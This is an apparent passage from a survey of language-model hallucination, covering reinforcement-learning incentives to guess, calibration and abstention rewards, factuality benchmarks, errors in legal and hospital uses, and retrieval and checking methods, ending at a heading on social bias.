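Reinforcement learning during post-training can also encourage guessing, and more directly than a leaderboard does, because it makes rewarded replies more probable. If only right answers are rewarded, guessing sometimes earns a reward and abstaining never does.

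Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. The rate fell for every model on all three test sets, and it ended below 10% in eleven of the twelve cases.

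They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Another model, o3-mini, wrote these by removing or blurring a necessary detail. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the words "with 1", the problem no longer has a single answer. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37, while the same model trained with unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

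Abstention on unanswerable questions rose to between 70% and 99% in the three larger models. The smallest model hardly improved on unanswerable math problems until they made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on most sets of solvable problems changed little or fell by up to five points, but on a set of 40 competition problems it fell by three to ten points. Llama's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

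Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, partly because they also abstained on unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. The test can't establish this because all the answerable questions came from mathematics and related problem sets. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would have done just as well. A check of 300 training samples also found that about 13% of o3-mini's versions were not properly unanswerable.

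### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the formula:

reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at the same confidence and −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

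If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is largest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer with the highest p.

A logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining would also reward honest confidence, but it could make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. With the squared penalty, the honest answer earns 0.09 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

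In the MIT experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not in the training data. But a false answer still reaches the user even when the model states low confidence in it. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore such warnings, so it may be better to withhold the answer.

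Training with a penalty L for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain when its confidence is too low. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthRL, which uses a fixed penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. A single model that answers only when its confidence meets a target set by the user would be more useful. For a target p, the matching penalty is L = p/(1 − p), so a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. An earlier attempt trained one model with many different targets, but it abstained equally often whatever the target.

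He and colleagues trace this failure to a step in a common training algorithm. The algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong reply earns −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%, while an abstention earns 0 at either target. The algorithm rescales the rewards to −1 for wrong replies and +1 for abstentions in both cases, which removes the difference between the targets. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve that difference, and such groups are rare.

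Leaving out the division solved this, but questions with high targets then dominated training because the penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. He and colleagues therefore scaled down all rewards for high targets, more strongly as training went on. Multiplying every reward for a given target by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

When the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the average abstention rate of their four-billion-parameter model on eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of given answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, but right answers also fell, from about 55% to 41%. The method clearly reduces hallucination, though accuracy was still nine points below the 90% target. The threshold rule guarantees the target only if the model estimates its own accuracy correctly.

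### The price of abstaining

A chatbot that often replies "I don't know" may lose users to one that always answers, and a developer might reasonably fear this more than a few extra errors. None of these experiments measured how users react to such replies. How much users would lose by not getting an answer depends on the answer the model would otherwise have given.

Kalai and colleagues report how GPT-5-mini performed on SimpleQA with and without a request to guess. With no stated rule about when to answer, it abstained on 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When asked for a best guess, it abstained on only 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. Asking for a best guess therefore added almost ten wrong answers for each additional right one.

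The objection is stronger when models abstain needlessly. The models Nguyen and colleagues tested did so on about a third of answerable questions. A user can't easily tell a needless abstention from a justified one, and may stop asking. A better internal signal would let a model answer more questions without giving more false answers.

A model can also indicate which part of a question it can answer, or label a guess as a guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining leave out these options, and that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The operator of a service could state one for them, and make it higher for drug doses than for pub quizzes. *I-CALM* (2026) takes this approach with existing models by describing the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt.

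But if a model abstains based on how familiar a name is, it will abstain more often on little-known people and places, and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns of the resulting disparity in coverage. Someone asking about a small town would get fewer answers than someone asking about Paris, even when the model had learned the relevant fact.

### When the wrong answer looks certain

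All these methods depend on wrong answers looking less certain than right ones, but some wrong answers look at least as certain. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 9% of all questions wrongly after the consistency check, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 20% wrongly. In these cases the model gave two answers that it judged to agree, but the answer was false. Among the answers that passed the check, roughly one in eight of Gemini's and more than one in three of Claude's were wrong.

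Widely repeated misconceptions, common facts that crowd out rare ones, and limited memory can all produce such errors. Training penalties can correct a particular misconception if the training questions cover it and the answer key is right, but they can't teach the model which of its other confident answers are false.

Consistently correct answers are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they appear. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. In one example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents gave that answer.

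Answers to related questions gave a better indication. Xu and colleagues checked whether the model also correctly answered questions about facts connected with each answer. In one set of tests with simulated agents, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts where the model did best on related questions and by 28.8% for those where it did worst. Asking related questions may help to identify isolated guesses. It is less likely to expose a false answer that fits well with everything else the model has learned, since the related answers could all be right.

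## How often do the best models still state falsehoods?

Leading models make far fewer factual errors than they did in 2025, but errors are still common on hard questions. In late 2026, the top-scoring model on one demanding test answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The company behind the test also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is above 50% for the same model. The two figures differ because they divide the same errors by different totals.

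### A test of hard factual questions

The test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions based on academic and industry sources. According to Artificial Analysis, a language-model agent wrote the questions.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, each model gets one attempt at each question and has no search engine or other tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each answer with the expected one and marks it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

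The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers as a percentage of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on 12% of the questions. It gave partial answers or abstained on the other 9%.

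| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Answers marked correct or incorrect | 12 / 91 | 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12 / 21 | 57% |

*Claude Fable 5.2, calculated from the accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis publishes. Because those are rounded, the last figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.*

The leaderboard gives Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to about 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes the model as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions", which wrongly suggests about four false answers in every hundred questions. The article's figure of roughly 22% for Grok 4.2 comes from the same benchmark and probably has the same problem.

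Voss places Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, because its net score would then be among the top three, which all belong to versions of Fable. Carbon therefore answers an estimated 1.5% to 2.3% of all questions incorrectly. It states far fewer falsehoods than Fable, but it leaves more than a third of the questions without a correct answer, compared with about a fifth for Fable.

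Which of the two models is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points instead, Fable's results would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon's would score between 24 and 52. Carbon would overtake Fable at a penalty between about 1.3 and 3.5. This assumes that telling the models the penalty would not change how they answer.

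A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate on this benchmark. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Some of the most knowledgeable models have high rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second only to Fable in accuracy, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Since Astra's accuracy is no higher than Fable's, it must have answered at least about 12% of all questions incorrectly.

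### The change since November 2025

In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the leader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score only slightly above 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest non-answer error rate, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The next-lowest rate was 48%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later raised the best net score to 33. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026, mainly through higher accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 1.1 of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 48, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 67. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but models scored about two points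 lower on average on the new one, so the change of version doesn't explain the rise.

Three successive versions of Fable show how knowledge and guessing combine.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Non-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

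*Calculated from figures published by Artificial Analysis. Those for Fable 5 date from September 2026 and imply a net score of about 43, slightly above the 40 reported in June.*

Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in September that Fable 5.1 knew more than Fable 5 but also guessed more. Its right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so its net score didn't change. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, wrong answers fell by half. If Fable 5.2 had still guessed as readily as Fable 5.1, it would have been wrong on about 15% of the questions. If we ignore the differences between the two test versions, roughly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from knowing more answers and the rest from guessing less often.

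Some of the added knowledge probably comes from larger model size. Artificial Analysis found a strong relation between size and accuracy among models with published parameter counts, as one would expect if size limits how many facts a model can store. But larger models don't necessarily guess less. In the first results, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it gave fewer wrong answers when it lacked the facts.

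Longer reasoning has helped less with factual recall. At its three highest effort settings, which let it reason for longer, Fable 5.2 answered 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions correctly. Another test, HLE-Diamond, has 500 questions that mainly require reasoning and 500 that mainly require knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. This fits the earlier argument that a model can't use reasoning to find an arbitrary fact it hasn't learned.

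These rates would be lower on the questions people usually ask, because Artificial Analysis looks for hard questions and removes those that most models can answer. It also tested Fable with a setting that passes requests flagged as unsafe to other Claude models, so those models may have given a few of the answers counted as Fable's.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test that Google DeepMind published on 24 November, measured how consistently 18 models avoid such mistakes. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

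The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The models could not search the web or run code.

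The top five models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on AA-Omniscience, passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

Astra's single-try error rate was 2.2%. If its errors were independent, it would pass only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so most of its errors must fall in a small number of families. The top five models also solved every family on at least some attempts, so asking one of these questions again may produce a different answer and reveal the error. Asking again did not reveal the SimpleQA errors that a model repeated in both of its answers.

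About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by mistaking a position or direction or miscounting objects. But more than half of the test's prompts (316 of 544) include a picture, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, which fits the earlier evidence that language models often fail to use what an image encoder has detected.

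The results don't give an error rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-try scores. That figure can't be compared with Astra's 92.4%, which required 16 correct answers in a row.

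### Invented citations in court

Errors also show up when people use these systems in practice. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted briefs with 15 nonexistent precedents and 8 made-up quotations.

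The tracker's count shows that invented citations are a real problem, sometimes with serious consequences. It can't show how often models invent them, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI. Suppose the first 200 cases came from 100,000 such filings and the next 1,400 from two million. The share of filings with a known invented citation would have fallen from 0.2% to 0.07%, even though the total number of cases rose eightfold. If the next 1,400 had also come from 100,000 filings, the share would have risen to 1.4%.

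The count also depends on lawyers and judges, because a case reaches the tracker only if a lawyer fails to check the citation and someone else notices and reports it. More careful lawyers would lower the count even if models invented just as many precedents, and more suspicious judges would raise it. The lawyers may also have used old or free models, so the count is weak evidence about the best models available at the time.

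The same is true of individual scandals outside the courts. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government for a report that cost about AU$440,000 and contained made-up academic references and an invented quotation. The case shows that such errors can get through a large firm's checks, but not how many other reports contain them.

### Summaries of hospital records

A study by Bodanki and colleagues does have a denominator. They examined Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' records, in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results.

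The researchers built a program that splits a summary into small factual statements and flags those it judges to be hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with doctors' judgements on the 295 statements in five others, where it agreed with the doctors 96.95% of the time. They then ran it on 671 more summaries, and it flagged 11.79% of their 40,452 statements.

Yesil Science describes this as nearly one in eight clinical facts being fabricated, which is too definite. If all the program's disagreements with the doctors went in the same direction, the true rate would be closer to 9% or 15%, depending on the direction. Five summaries are also too few to measure the program's accuracy well. The rate counts a minor detail the same as a wrong diagnosis, so it doesn't show how many patients could have come to harm.

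The tool had other weaknesses that the hallucination rate doesn't measure. On average, it drew on 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. When the researchers generated summaries a second time, 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Both summaries in a pair can be true if they select different facts, but a doctor who reads only one may miss something important. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification.

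These figures come from one product used on long and complicated records. For simple summaries, Voss cites much lower rates from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, including 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4. The leaderboard may count errors differently, so the gap doesn't show how much harder hospital records are.

### Many claims in one text

A low error rate can still leave many texts with a mistake in them, because a long answer makes many claims. If each of n claims has an independent probability p of being false, then

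probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 100 claims, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 100 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

*Probability that a text contains at least one error, if errors are independent.*

For a text of 100 claims to have a 95% chance of being free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

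Real errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get every later claim about them wrong, and Astra's errors on the easy questions were also concentrated. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more texts free of mistakes but puts more mistakes in the others. In an extreme case, one text in a hundred would be entirely false and the rest entirely true, so only 1% of texts would contain an error, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent.

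The average number of errors per text is the number of claims multiplied by the error rate, whether or not the errors cluster. For 100 claims at a 1% error rate, that is one error. The hospital summaries contained about 60 statements each, so at the flagged rate of 11.79%, each summary would contain about seven hallucinated statements on average. A doctor would have to check all 60 statements to find them.

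## How far do retrieval and checking reduce the errors?

A model that can look up a fact doesn't have to store it, so retrieval avoids two major causes of hallucination: limited memory and facts that appear too rarely in the training text. On short questions, it removes most errors. Without search, GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. With reasoning and web search, it scored 95.1%, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

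Longer answers are harder to get right, because the model has to find several documents, choose between them and report each one accurately.

### From the question to the citation

Suppose someone asks an assistant who the mayor of a small town is and when the mayor took office. The software turns the question into a search query, selects a few of the results and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer with links.

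A search for a town's mayor may miss the council's website or return pages about another town with the same name. Even if it finds the right page, the selection step may choose an old news article about the previous mayor. The model may then overlook a date while reading. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews evidence that moving a passage within a long prompt changes how well a model uses it. In its answer, the model may take the name from the page but add a year from memory. Finally, it may cite a page that doesn't mention the mayor.

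If each of these five steps worked 97% of the time and failures were independent, at least one step would fail for about 14% of answers. When a question needs several searches, an error in one can also carry over to the next. If the user asks where the mayor's predecessor was born and the first search finds the wrong predecessor, the later searches will return consistent information about the wrong person.

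The same wrong answer can come from different steps, which need different remedies. Huang suggests finding the cause by changing the evidence given to the model. If the model answers correctly when given a verified passage, the fault was in the search or selection. If it still answers wrongly, a better search engine won't fix the error.

### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues' test has 950 starting questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. To limit costs, the researchers used only 100 questions from each field except programming, where they used all 200. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation had three replies.

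An automatic judge took up to five claims from each reply, looked for the cited source and read its full text, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, functions and arguments, and failed the whole reply if it found one.

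| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

*Hallucination rates from Fan and colleagues, as a share of claims or, for programming, of whole replies. GPT-5.2 used its reasoning mode.*

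Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. The two small increases, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming, could be due to chance. On the legal questions, longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Its rate was 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting without search.

These rates include true claims with the wrong reference, so they are not rates of false statements. A model without search has to cite references from memory. With search, the share of claims with a faulty reference on the research questions fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's.

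One reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more papers and Claude more encyclopedias, which probably explains much of why Claude's rate was lower.

Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's earlier replies become part of its prompt. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation instead, as the questions became narrower.

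The judge makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. The rates could therefore be off by several percentage points, though this wouldn't change the conclusion that many cited claims lack support. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

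### Legal and news assistants

Of the 250 legal questions, 200 come from an earlier study by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025 in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They tested commercial research tools that retrieve documents from legal publishers' databases. The publishers had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

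The later rates of 33.0% and 35.6% are not directly comparable with Westlaw's similar rate, because they were measured per claim rather than per answer and come from general models that search the open web. They show that the same kinds of questions remained difficult, but not whether the commercial tools have improved.

AI answers about news have similar problems with sources. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to judge about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 45% also includes answers that failed to separate opinion from fact or to give enough context, although it is often quoted as an error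 rate.

Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. An earlier BBC study of the same four products found significant problems in 51% of answers. That study covered only the BBC, so the larger study's lower overall figure is weak evidence of improvement.

### When the documents disagree

A search often returns documents that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this happens for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

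Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how 13 models with downloadable weights choose between such documents. They used fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each model saw two tables about the same subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured each answer's probability with no sources named, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured the change. If the probability of one answer rose from 50% to 65%, for example, the preference for its source was 15 percentage points. They also swapped the order of the tables, because models often favour a table for its position.

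The overall ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable for settling a date of birth, but less so for matters that a government has reason to conceal.

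However, repeating the claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Repetition should count only if the sources are independent. Suppose only two answers are possible, and a public register is right 90% of the time and a social media post 60% of the time. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the register and 1.5 to 1 for a single post. If five independent posts agree on the other answer, their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the register's answer is still more likely to be right. A sixth independent post would tip the balance. If the posts all copy the first one, their odds remain 1.5 to 1 however many there are.

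Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. But models also need to be able to leave a conflict unresolved. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability, in some cases only 0.2%, even when neither table had a source.

Models also repeat claims from documents they should ignore. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models one untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, along with 15 irrelevant ones, and asked a question that only the untrustworthy document answered. In one story, a character remembers reading that a fictional government institute has a budget of $9.5 billion. Although the models were told to ignore unreliable sources and abstain if they weren't confident, every model failed more than 35% of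 the time, and most copied the unreliable answer nearly every time.

The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different answer, such as an encyclopedia article that put the budget at $11 billion. They could also identify which sources were more trustworthy when asked directly, but they often didn't reject a bad source when it was all they had. Models that reason before answering did better, partly because they first wrote an assessment of each source. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The documents were mostly synthetic, but the models generally did worse on real news articles, where reliable and unreliable sources are more similar in style.

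An answer can also report only one side when its sources disagree. Most factuality checks miss this because they accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it. Liu and colleagues' method compares every claim with each document separately and flags a claim if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. The method was correct in about 93% of 2,293 test cases.

They then gave three models 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, along with documents on both sides. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the answers conflicted with at least one document while agreeing with another. Telling the models to give a balanced answer lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and a stronger version of the instruction made one model slightly worse.

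A flagged claim can be correct. One test question asks who wrote *Dreams from My Father*, and some of the documents falsely name Joe Biden. If a model answers "Barack Obama" and ignores those documents, the method flags its claim. The method measures whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among the documents, which is useful on contested questions but can be the wrong goal when one document is false.

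Making a model rely more heavily on its documents can also make it repeat their errors. Context-aware decoding compares each word's probability with and without the retrieved passage, and favours words that the passage makes more likely. As Huang points out, if the passage contains a wrong date, this can make the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate. Labelling each passage with its source can help, but in one experiment Huang reviews, the labels raised overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points and lowered it on one test.

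### Asking several times

Some wrong answers reveal themselves because the model gives a different one each time. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a way to measure this in *Nature*, which they called semantic entropy. Entropy is a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

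where p is the share of answers in each group. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.

Suppose a model gives five answers about when a bridge opened: "1932", "In 1932", "It opened to traffic in 1932", "1929" and "1934". The wording is different each time, so a program that compared only the text would find five separate answers and an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible value. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the entropy is

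−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

If all five answers meant 1932, the entropy would be 0. A developer can set an entropy threshold above which the system abstains or searches for more evidence.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is therefore useful but far from reliable. It can also raise false alarms, since a model asked to name a river in France may give five different correct answers.

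The method misses errors that the model repeats consistently, as does the check that compared two answers to each SimpleQA question. Huang writes that agreement between samples from one model "supplies no independent witness". Retrieval can make this worse. If the assistant has retrieved the old article about the town's previous mayor, all five answers may name that person, which would make the entropy 0.

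### Checking each claim against a source

Another approach is to split a finished answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and correct or remove those without support. This can catch errors the model makes consistently, because the evidence comes from outside the model. A model that writes its own checking questions and answers them from memory may repeat the original mistake.

The quality of the check depends on how much the checker reads. Fan and colleagues compared two checkers with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim. SAFE, an older program that uses the short excerpts displayed by a search engine, agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of judgements. Their own checker, which reads whole documents, agreed on 87.9%.

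Suppose 30% of the claims in a text lack support, and a checker of about this quality wrongly accepts 12% of these and wrongly rejects 12% of the supported claims. Out of every 1,000 claims, it would accept 36 unsupported and 616 supported ones. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 30% to about 5.5%, but the checker would also reject 84 supported claims.

A system can also make doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them, for example by replacing an exact date with a decade. One group of methods uses test questions with known answers to decide how much of a draft to keep, so that the remaining text is correct at a chosen rate. That rate is guaranteed only if users' questions resemble the test questions, and the remaining text may not be very informative.

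Claim checking misses errors in the sources. It also misses omissions, because there is no claim to check. The hospital summaries that used only a small part of the patient's notes could leave out an important diagnosis and still pass the check.

### Exact checkers

In a few fields, a program can check an answer exactly. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The model can then keep trying until the checker accepts a proof. If c is the probability that an attempt is right and a is the probability that the checker accepts a wrong one, then

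share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − c)a / ((1 − c)a + c)

This assumes that the attempts are independent and the checker accepts every right answer.

| Probability that an attempt is right | Checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts | Checker accepts 1% | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.8% | 49.7% | 0% |

*Share of accepted answers that are wrong, calculated from the formula.*

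An imperfect checker works well on easy problems but badly on hard ones, where the model makes many wrong attempts and the checker accepts some of them. With an exact checker, a weak model takes longer, but none of its wrong attempts are accepted. A model that is right 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to find a correct answer, and about 460 to have a 99% chance of finding one. If it never finds a proof, the system can abstain by reporting that it failed, instead of making a false statement.

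A proof checker can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Someone has to translate the question into the checker's language, and a mistake there can make the formal statement easier to prove than the original question. If the translation includes contradictory assumptions, any statement can be proved from them, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

Running a program is a less complete check. It immediately exposes many invented functions, such as `read_jsonl` in the Python library pandas (an example from Fan and colleagues), but only in the parts of the program that run. Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, and a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. Even an invented package may install successfully if an attacker has published malicious code under that name.

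Most answers to factual questions can't be checked exactly, but some parts of an answer can. A complete court database can show whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in the judgment. An AI legal assistant that looked up every citation and removed those it couldn't find could eliminate invented precedents. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument still requires a person or another model to read and interpret it.

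## Where does social bias come from, and could neutral data prevent it?

A program that looks up citations can expose an invented court case, but it can't detect most social bias, because a biased output doesn't have to contain a false statement. If a model writes a hundred stories about engineers and makes every engineer a man, each story is acceptable by itself, and only the pattern is biased. That pattern comes partly from the training text and partly from developers' decisions about which text to keep and which answers to reward.

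### Learning stereotypes along with facts

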